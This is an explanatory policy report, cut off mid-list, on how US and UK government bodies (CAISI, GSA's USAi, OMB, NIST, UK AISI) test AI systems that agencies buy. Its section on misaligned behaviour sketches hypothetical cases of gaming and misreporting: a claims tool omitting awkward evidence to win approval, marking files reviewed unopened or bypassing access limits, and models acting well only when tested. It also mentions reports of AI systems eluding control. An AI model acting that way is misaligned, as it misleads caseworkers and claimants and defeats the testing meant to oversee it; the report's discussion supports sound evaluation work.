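# Testing AI for government use: one central evaluation service or a testing team in each agency

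## What does testing an AI system for government use involve, and who does it?

Government agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft letters, search records, write software and help decide cases. Most recent systems run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to instructions with text, code or commands to other software. Testing such a system means giving it tasks, or attacking it, under controlled conditions and recording what it does, so that an official can decide whether to buy it, restrict it or switch it off. One central body can do this for every agency, or each agency can do it for itself. Most arrangements combine the two in some way, because testing covers several jobs that require different knowledge.

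### From the developer to the agency desk

A hypothetical benefits agency wants a tool that reads disability claims, summarises the medical evidence and suggests whether the claimant qualifies. The tool runs on a commercial language model. Testing can happen at four points between the company that trained the model and the caseworker who reads the suggestion.

Testing starts with *model evaluation*, which means testing an AI model apart from any particular use. The model's developer can do this, or an outside body with early access. Much of this work is benchmarking, where testers score the model on a fixed set of questions. Some of it is *red-teaming*, where people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, does this kind of work before models are released, under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that its parent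 body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced.

Central evaluation tends to test whether a model is dangerous in general. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark in October 2026, through a partnership with CAISI, to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released for public comment in November, is about "uplift", roughly how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. A chemistry benchmark doesn't test whether the model can read a rheumatologist's letter, which the benefits agency needs to know.

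Next, a vendor turns the model into a product by adding standing instructions, a search function over stored documents, filters, and perhaps permission to open files or send messages. Each addition can introduce faults. For example, a model that protects private information when tested alone may leak it once the search function retrieves the wrong claimant's file. Testers at this stage therefore need the assembled system, and they also have to check ordinary computer security.

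The next kind of testing is *use-context evaluation*, which tests the whole system as one agency will use it, with its data, staff, tools and procedures. For the claims tool, the test would include badly scanned hospital records, the agency's actual eligibility rules, and caseworkers with a backlog. The caseworkers belong in the test because a wrong suggestion does much less harm if they catch it, and how often they catch it depends on how much time they have and how much they have come to trust the tool.

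Testing should continue after deployment because a test can go out of date when the developer updates the model, the vendor adds a feature, the legislature changes the eligibility rules, or claimants learn which phrases get results. Agencies can sample outputs for human review, track errors and appeals, and repeat earlier tests after a change.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), argues that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by the developers or by outside testers the developers pick. That is an overstatement, given CAISI's agreements. But CAISI, which lacks a permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so a buyer who relies on public evidence still depends almost entirely on those evaluations.

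### Misaligned behaviour

Testers look for plain errors, such as a misread date, and for *misaligned behaviour*, in which a model pursues something other than what its users intend. Misaligned behaviour can arise because developers train models to score well on a measure that is only a stand-in for what people want. Suppose the vendor of the claims tool tunes it on how often caseworkers accept its suggestions. The tool may then learn to write confident summaries that leave out awkward evidence, because busy caseworkers accept those. Every sentence in such a summary could be true, so the summary could pass a test that only checks facts.

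The risks are greater when the system can act as well as write. A tool with access to the case database might mark a file as reviewed without opening it, or bypass an access limit to finish a task. ABC News describes "alarming reports" in 2026 of AI systems eluding their makers' control, after which President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves.

An agency buying an AI tool has two reasons to test it for slant instead of leaving that to the developer. First, the agency answers to the claimants, and a slant that would affect a few dozen files if it came from one bad caseworker can affect every file the tool handles. Second, inspecting a system is a poor substitute for trying it out. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes any given system's behaviour hard to predict.

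Misalignment is hard to test for. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. A model's behaviour also depends partly on its tools and permissions, so a test that finds no misalignment in the model without tools is fairly weak evidence about the same model when it can access a claims database.

### Central, in-house or mixed

A *central evaluation service* is one government body that tests AI models or systems on behalf of many agencies. *In-house testing* is testing done by the agency that will use the system, with its own staff or contractors it directs. (A consultancy on the agency's payroll therefore counts as in-house.)

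Central and agency testing can be combined in several ways. A central body can test the model while each agency tests its own use of it. The central body can also write the methods and supply the software while agencies run the tests. Under *reuse of results*, an agency accepts another body's test results instead of repeating the test.

Five considerations bear on the choice:

1. Skilled evaluators are scarce and expensive, so a government may be unable to staff a good team in every agency.
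2. An agency knows its own data, rules, staff and public better than an outside tester does.
3. Testers who answer to the people who want the system in service have a reason to find little wrong with it.
4. Some government work is classified, and testers without the right clearances, networks and data cannot examine it.
5. When every agency relies on one evaluator, that evaluator's mistake becomes everyone's mistake.

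The *miss rate* is the share of real flaws that a test fails to find, so a test that catches 80 of 100 flaws has a miss rate of 20%. A *correlated blind spot* is a flaw that many agencies miss at once because they all rely on the same evaluator or the same method. Even twenty agencies with separate testing teams can share a blind spot if they all run the same benchmark.

### The bodies involved

CAISI has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported at the time. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after the federal government replaced the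 term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate. This report uses "CAISI" for all three periods.

The centre's remit is to work with companies more than with agencies. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Its work for agencies that buy AI is set out in other documents, chiefly the Action Plan.

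The General Services Administration (GSA) buys and runs shared services for US federal agencies, including USAi, a platform where agencies try out and compare AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency, is involved in the classified work, which includes a classified benchmark for AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced AI models. It too was called a "safety" institute until 2025.

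### What the Action Plan asks for

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST, including CAISI, publish guidelines and resources so that agencies can conduct "their own evaluations" for their distinct missions and for compliance with existing law. The plan does not include a central evaluation service. The White House also called for CAISI to host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they have learned about building evaluations. It called for the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to invest in testbeds, which are secure settings where researchers can pilot AI systems under realistic conditions.

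Other parts of the plan are more centralised. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), lists a GSA-managed "procurement toolbox" that would let agencies choose models and see what other agencies use. It also lists a scheme to lend AI specialists to agencies that need them. CAISI is to evaluate the most advanced systems for national-security risks, working with the systems' developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats.

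The plan therefore divides testing between the centre and the agencies, roughly by stage. The centre tests models for national-security dangers and writes methods, and the agencies test their own uses. These are only recommended actions, and agencies can't use guidelines until they are written. In March 2026 CAISI and GSA signed an agreement to produce more guidelines, covering assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

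### What agencies must test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, imposed the binding duties in two memoranda issued on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they buy it.

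M-25-21 places its heaviest requirements on *high-impact AI*, which OMB defines as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can still be high-impact with a human in the loop. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, and decisions on benefits.

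The claims tool appears to fit the definition, but the agency could argue that the tool only summarises and that the caseworker decides. If the agency concludes that a use on the list falls outside the definition, an official must document that conclusion for the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official each agency has to name for AI matters. Agencies can avoid a good deal of testing this way. For example, pre-employment screening for federal jobs is on OMB's list, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category.

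For a use that does count as high-impact, OMB requires the agency to:

- test before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and prepare plans to reduce the risks;
- complete an impact assessment, including comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development and a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- keep monitoring after deployment, so as to detect changes in the system, its data or its context.

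Agencies also have duties on staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. They had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI function.

The testers, the independent reviewer and the official who signs all belong to the agency or work at its direction. OMB instructs agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, but it names no outside body whose approval they need.

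An agency's Chief AI Officer may also waive any of the requirements for a specific application without OMB's approval. The officer must first find in writing that compliance would leave people's safety or rights less protected overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary. Pilot programmes are exempt as well if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

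### Testing without access to the model's internals

Most agencies will never see the source code, training data or weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs) of the model they buy. OMB still requires them to test it by other methods. M-25-21 gives two examples: querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results.

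The second method is hard to reconcile with M-25-22, in which OMB directs agencies to run independent evaluations on data they have defined themselves. That data should resemble the data in real use and "should not be accessible to the vendor", because a vendor that has seen the test data can train its system on it, and the score then no longer measures anything useful. M-25-22 does let vendors run tests "when most appropriate", but the agency must watch the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

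Even the first method can expose the test questions, because when the model runs on the vendor's computers, every question passes through them. An agency can limit the damage with a contract term that bars the vendor from training on the agency's data. OMB requires such a term for commercially available systems unless the agency consents to the training. Another option is a test environment on the agency's own network, which OMB asks agencies to consider. A cautious agency would also hold back a second set of questions until the final check.

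### What the buying rules add

M-25-22 extends testing beyond high-impact uses. When agencies evaluate proposals, they must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" and, where practicable, should ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, and OMB suggests every three or six months. Vendors must give the agency the access and time to complete its evaluation and may not stop it from sharing test results internally.

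OMB's wording is softer on updates, the stage when test results go out of date fastest. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and only asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. M-25-21 does call for reassessing high-impact uses after significant modifications, but an agency can hardly do that if nobody tells it about the update.

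Neither memorandum appears to have been replaced. The White House's list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes no title that supersedes either one. OMB added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), in December 2025. It implements a presidential order that agencies buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write these principles into their contracting policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. GSA has also written AI-specific contract language, which takes effect on October 19, 2026 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

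These rules leave out large areas of government AI. Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence systems, military command and weapons. The intelligence agencies are exempt from M-25-22 and from the high-impact practices in M-25-21, though OMB encourages them to follow those practices. A separate government process for advanced models took shape during 2026, with many of its details confidential, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them. The buying rules therefore require no AI test for a word processor that suggests phrases to the benefits agency's caseworkers, even if some of those phrases end up in a letter refusing a claim.

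## How does the US shared testing service for civilian agencies work?

USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025, is the closest thing US civilian agencies have to a central evaluation service. It is also a chatbot service, built on GSAi, the chatbot GSA had given its own staff that March. GSA announced USAi as an "evaluation suite" that would also write code and summarise documents for government users. The testing is therefore part of a programme whose larger aim is to get agencies using AI.

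### How a model gets onto the platform

GSA picks the models. One official described its role as "curator of sorts" in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, and said that American-made models were the main focus. Each model goes through three evaluations before agencies can try it:

1. a safety evaluation, which covers such things as whether the model produces hate speech;
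2. a performance evaluation, which covers how well it answers questions;
3. red-teaming, to find out how well it holds up under attack.

Teams that work specifically on USAi review the safety results, and GSA says it welcomes input from the agencies.

All three are model evaluations. If the hypothetical benefits agency wanted to try the commercial model behind its claims tool, GSA would have tested that model without the search function, the eligibility rules or the caseworkers. The officials who described the process to FedScoop gave no pass marks, so it's hard to know what results would count as failing.

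### What an agency gets

An agency joins by signing a memorandum of understanding, and GSA then sets up a separate environment for it, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. Staff can use the models in their daily work through a chat window, and programmers can connect their own software to the models. Administrators can look at GSA's evaluation data and compare models on cost, speed, usability and bias.

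The bias scores come from NIST controls and commercial tools. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) that GSA tells users which models score highest and lowest. Shive didn't explain what the score measures, and "bias" can mean several things. For example, a model could be even-handed about politics and still treat claimants worse when their doctors write poor English.

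Each agency gets its own copy of USAi, including the part that records how people use the models. Shive said GSA deliberately separated these records so that it can't see other agencies' usage data. This protects agencies whose staff type sensitive information into the chat window. But if the benefits agency discovers a model misreading dates on hospital forms, neither GSA nor the next agency to try that model will find out unless the benefits agency reports it. Some usage data evidently does reach GSA, though. In MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described a wide gap between heavy and light users across the federal workforce.

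GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said at a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026) that more than 25 agencies were using the platform in June 2026. MeriTalk reported that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. A week later, Bordoloi (2026) cited MeriTalk in CDO Magazine but gave the number of planned additions as 16. One of the figures is probably a mishearing, since "sixteen" and "sixty" sound alike.

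In September 2025, the platform had models from six companies (OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft), two more than at launch, and GSA was considering others. A current count of models is hard to find.

### Why GSA wants agencies to share

In October 2026, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture work, argued for a shared service (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). He said that agencies running separate pilots keep "solving the same problems over and over and over again in different ways". GSA would handle the "boring" parts, acquisition and testing, so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". He also said that agencies save months on the authority to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on government networks. By the time an agency finishes a long trial of one model, there may be a much better one.

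Lynch argued that an agency can't expand a pilot project without a way to judge whether it is safe. "People need a safe, secure sandbox to try out these projects", he said.

The argument that a shared service avoids duplicate work is strong for tests that would give the same result at every agency. For example, 25 agencies would gain little by each checking whether the same model produces hate speech. The argument is weaker for tests whose results depend on an agency's own data and staff.

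Small agencies have the most to gain. One told GSA that "it would not be possible for us to have these kinds of capabilities" without USAi. GSA itself published the comment, without naming the agency, and the comment is about having AI tools, not testing them. Still, an agency that couldn't set up AI tools on its own is unlikely to put together a team to test them.

The service stopped being free for agencies in September 2026, when GSA introduced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). How much agencies save now depends partly on the fee.

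### The agreement with CAISI

Under the March 2026 agreement, CAISI provides the measurement expertise and GSA runs the platform. GSA's announcement commits CAISI to supplying software tools and guidance on method, which are meant to help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose benchmarks, interpret the scores, and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". The hands-on tests could matter most, because they would take USAi beyond testing models on their own and some way towards use-context evaluation. However, a workflow that GSA sets up on a shared platform would still differ from the work of the benefits agency's claims office.

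GSA expects the partnership to help agencies "avoid duplicating efforts, lower costs, and move more quickly" from experiments to full deployment. It didn't estimate the savings.

Neither agency promised that CAISI would test systems on other agencies' behalf. NIST presented the agreement as carrying out the Action Plan's instruction to help agencies run their own evaluations. An agency that uses USAi therefore still has to choose a model for its purpose and do the testing that OMB requires itself. The guidelines and checklists that GSA and CAISI plan to write would make that work easier.

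As of early December 2026, GSA and CAISI do not appear to have published those guidelines or checklists. In August, NIST released a related draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework, where TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. AI systems go through a set of events, like athletes in a decathlon, and each event produces data on something the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments until October 6. The draft doesn't seem to be a product of the agreement with GSA, but it takes a similar approach, since NIST intends it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". An agency with a couple of capable evaluators could do a lot with this method, but one with none would probably have to hire a contractor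 to apply it.

### Testing powers in GSA's contracts

GSA also influences testing through its AI contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026 and gives the government rights to test a model after buying it. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its standing regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may choose to add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to put it into the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of government-wide contracts, in November.

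The clause covers chatbots, agents, document and productivity tools, and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). So the word processor that suggests phrases to caseworkers, which OMB's buying rules leave out, could come under the clause if the agency buys it on a GSA contract. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor presumably couldn't use its standard terms to forbid the tests the clause allows.

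Under the testing provisions quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend use of the model "at any time". The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially increases biased output, weakens the model's safeguards, or makes the model less capable or less truthful.

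The assessments are useful mainly if vendors can't prepare for them. GSA's June draft of the clause allowed unannounced tests on the government's own benchmarks, which the government didn't have to disclose in advance, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains.

The duty to report changes is firmer than anything in OMB's memoranda, under which agencies need only consider requiring notice of new features. But it leaves a large gap, because the contractor only has to report changes that make the model worse and is the first to judge whether they do. If an update raised a model's scores on most benchmarks but changed how it reads handwritten dates, the contractor would have no reason to report it, and the benefits agency would find out from its own testing or from claimants' complaints. If the seven days run from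 the change, the agency could also process a week of claims on a worse model before hearing about it.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the clause as combining notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy this. Notice alone isn't much use to a buyer who can't try the new model, so this combination may be the most valuable part for agencies with their own testers.

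### What contractors objected to

Many contractors sell access to other companies' models, and they objected to being held accountable for how those models behave. Palantir, a data-analysis company that offers outside models on its platform, called it "irrational and contrary to established procurement law" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how someone else's AI works. A coalition of government contractors argued that its members can't guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose intermediate steps. Will (2026) reported both objections in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Both affect the seven-day rule, because a reseller can't report a change that the developer never mentioned.

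GSA eased some requirements in the final clause. Obligations pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" in vetting them. But the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, so a reseller still needs its supplier to tell it about updates.

ACT (2026), a trade group, wanted GSA to judge "material change" by risk, in line with NIST's risk-management framework, and to give contractors a reasonable period to fix problems before terminating a contract for non-compliance. The final wording limits the reporting duty to changes that materially worsen the model, which is similar to the first request. The suspension terms became less favorable to contractors, because the June draft let the government suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" and the final clause has no such end point.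 However, GSA capped what a contractor might have to pay for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

The wording on ideological content drew criticism from outside industry too. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use it to shut out vendors whose models produce output they dislike. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported these comments along with GSA's reply that the revisions "clarify definitions and contractor obligations, and improve commercial workability". That reply doesn't resolve McSherry's objection, because until GSA defines what the test is meant to detect, neither a vendor nor another agency can tell what a bad score would mean.

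### NIST's private test data

A separate NIST programme could eventually let agencies have models tested on their own data. In July, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST then tests the models on the data and publishes the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

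NIST keeps the data private mainly so that developers can't train their models on it, which is also why OMB tells agencies to keep test data away from vendors. Developers can train on a published test by accident, because it tends to end up in the internet text and images they use. NIST (2026) also points out that private tests can use material that its owner wouldn't want to publish. Disability claims would be one example.

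This division of labour would suit the benefits agency, which would choose realistic files and define the task while NIST did the careful measuring. It is still an ambition. AITE started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. NIST plans to accept very few new tests and models in the first phase. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually, with enough security for sensitive but unclassified operational data.

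A good AITE score would also be weak evidence that a system can do a different job. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, at least while the programme has so few datasets and tasks. NIST says it does not approve, recommend or endorse products.

### Does a listing count as approval?

A USAi listing also isn't formal approval. Shive said in 2025 that USAi gives users a baseline for meeting their obligation "to vet and verify and validate" what they buy, and that each agency must decide for itself what risk is acceptable. OMB's testing requirements include no exception for models on the platform.

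An agency could easily treat a listing as approval, and GSA encourages this in its sales pitch. Whitman said in May 2026 that agencies can "look at our evals" and ensure that a model is safe and fit for their purpose. Palmer's remark about turning the key goes further. A small agency that has paid GSA to handle the testing may not see why it should test again, even though GSA's three evaluations don't cover its use. The risk has probably grown since 2025, when Whitman didn't expect agencies to use USAi in the long term. By October 2026 Palmer was describing a move from small pilots to broader "operational use".

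It is also unclear whether the tests have affected what agencies buy. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) describes USAi as a way to test-drive models "before committing to a purchase", but no public example has surfaced of an agency choosing or rejecting a model because of a USAi score. Unreported cases may well exist, since agencies seldom explain such decisions and GSA can't see most of their usage data. xAI's chatbot Grok was missing from the platform at launch, when GSA was already interested in it for government use, but FedScoop did not attribute the omission to a test result.

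Early in 2026 the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over how the Pentagon could use its model. This was the best-known change in federal AI buying that year, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it a "very public breakup". Anthropic's models had passed GSA's evaluations and had been on USAi since it opened.

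## How does the United Kingdom divide the work?

Britain also has a central body that tests AI models, UK AISI. It looks for serious dangers in the most advanced models and reports to AI companies, security agencies and ministers. It doesn't test models for departments that are buying them, so departments have to do their own testing. Most of the instructions they get for doing so are non-binding guidance.

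### What UK AISI tests

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four early priorities: whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or build a weapon, whether it harms society in ways such as manipulation or biased output, how easily attackers can break its safeguards, and whether it could escape human control. The institute concentrates on "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones.

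In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described a tiered testing method that the institute was piloting. Testers start with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run and up to two weeks to check and report. If the results are worrying or surprising, people spend another week or two devising attacks and examining individual successes and failures. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert red-teaming and can also get a study comparing people who use the model with people who use ordinary tools such as internet search.

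The tiers amount to a fairly thorough evaluation of a model, but none of them involves a department's staff, records or rules. The institute warns that its automated tests don't mirror real-world use and can't support strong claims on their own.

Since "safety" became "security" in its name, the UK's AI Security Institute has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters and on why models flatter their users. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* is therefore only partly right that the institute's remit is narrow and shrank with the name change, with less attention to biased algorithms. But Raconteur's advice that buyers must still check for themselves how a service behaves fits everything the institute has published.

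There's no sign that UK AISI regularly tests products that departments are buying, though it may do unpublished work for them. Its founding paper mentions giving "relevant parts of the UK government" technical support to understand AI systems, as one possible activity. But its blog, which goes back to February 2024, listed no tests of products that departments were buying as of late October 2026. The closest thing is a pilot study of whether AI models make workers more productive at common tasks.

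### Where the findings go

The findings go back to developers, who use them to strengthen their models' safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documentation for several leading models lists multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, which has about a sixth of UK AISI's funding.

UK AISI depends on the developers' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

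The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which leads the government's cyber defence, is another main recipient. It works closely with UK AISI, and the two have helped departments directly. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* announced that two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The government's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, explains that teams got access to frontier models and built their own tools alongside specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC. This is probably the most practical help that departments have had from UK AISI, but the teams were using AI to test government software rather than testing the AI itself.

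The AI Security Institute communicates directly with ministers. It wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on November 29, 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs, including the institute's warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In 2025, the institute ran exercises and briefings across government to help teams plan for new capabilities.

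Regulators are also supposed to receive UK AISI's findings. Under British policy, each regulator deals with AI as people use it in its own field. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes this division of work. It lists AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts as users of UK AISI's results, but doesn't mention procurement.

UK AISI's evaluations seem to have no formal route into procurement. DSIT ruled out certification at the start, saying that UK AISI would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The institute later called the science "too nascent" for certification. It also withholds much of what a buyer would want to see. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests, and would publish only selected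 results.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI for sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and that the UK's accreditation body then certify firms that meet them. They acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a political decision.

For now, UK AISI's software is more useful to a department than its findings are. Inspect, the institute's program for running evaluations, is open source, so a department with capable staff could run its own tests with the same software.

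### What departments must do

The firmest duties come from general law. Data protection law requires a department to assess the impact before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, as the claims tool almost certainly would. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect groups such as disabled people.

The equality duty can require public bodies to test their software for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it, because the force had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, and the court didn't accept that as an excuse. The judges allowed for independent verification, so a central test could in principle help a department meet the duty.

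Government policy requires central departments to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. They must publish records of the algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Describing a tool in this way is much easier than testing it, but departments were still slow to comply. They had published only 33 records as of January 2025, according to Computer Weekly.

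The rest is guidance. The UK government's AI Playbook gives civil servants ten principles, and the government's *AI Playbook Posters* tell teams to put "robust testing processes" in place for bias, invented answers and drift (gradual change in how a system performs). Departments can also consult the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*. *Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the Treasury and Cabinet Office have issued guidance on measuring whether an AI tool has the effects a department wanted.

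A network of government testers has written a more detailed framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), now part of the Government Digital Service, introduced it in *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025). The framework covers systems that departments buy as well as ones they build, from planning to monitoring in live use. It combines model evaluation with tests of the whole system, including its data flows and interfaces. This covers most of what use-context evaluation requires, but each team has to do the evaluation itself.

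Take-up of the cross-government framework is hard to judge. The NHS Business Services Authority, which runs payments and other services for the health service, writes in *Testing AI* that its testers are "considering" a framework based on it.

### A stricter draft

Central officials know that this arrangement produces uneven results. CDDO's draft model for running AI services, *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (May 2026), describes departments' approaches as inconsistent, with some teams adding too many controls and others too few. It sorts uses into four risk tiers and sets minimum test scores for each.

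The claims tool would fall into at least the third tier, which includes benefits triage. It would have to get at least 92% of a held-back set of test cases right, with a gap of no more than five percentage points between protected groups. Unsupported statements could appear in at most 2% of answers. These requirements aren't especially demanding. A tool that only just met the accuracy requirement, and did equally well in real use, would get 800 of every 10,000 claims wrong. The draft puts services for vulnerable people, who could well include disability claimants, in the top tier. That tier requires at least 95% accuracy, independent assurance and an external audit.

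The British draft is stricter about updates than GSA's contract clause, which requires contractors to report only changes that make a model materially worse. Under the draft, if the supplier changed the model in any way, a third-tier service would pause until the department had tested the new version, and a top-tier service would halt until its senior owner signed off.

The draft calls seven of its commitments "mandatory", including a named owner, impact assessments and a monitoring plan, but no department has to follow them yet. The page that links to the model, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, is marked as an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page".

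The centre does check some work. Assessors judge digital services against the government's 14-point Service Standard, and under the draft the same assessment would cover evidence about AI. Assessors would mostly review tests that the department had already run. Central teams have also built AI tools for other departments, such as Redbox, an assistant for civil servants.

### What auditors and MPs found

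The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies about AI in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that responded, 37% had already deployed AI and 70% described skills as a barrier to adopting it. This suggests that many were short of skills before most of this guidance existed. The survey is weak evidence about whether departments can test AI now, because the bodies were reporting on themselves and it predates the Playbook and the testing framework.

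The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, followed up with *Use of AI in Government* in March 2025. The committee doubted that the latest reforms would fix the shortage of digital skills when earlier ones had failed. It also found that old technology was holding AI back. An estimated 28% of central government systems were out of date in 2024 (FutureScot, *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*, 2025), and 21 of the 72 riskiest had no money for repairs (Computing, *Legacy tech is blocking UK government’s AI plans, says watchdog*, 2025). Old systems also make testing harder, because a department can't easily try a claims tool on realistic files if it struggles to get them out of a 30-year-old database.

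DSIT committed itself to carrying out the committee's recommendations in full, but most of the deadlines slipped. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of DSIT's letter to the committee of May 18, 2026, gives the new dates:

- work on how government buys AI moved from January to September 2026;
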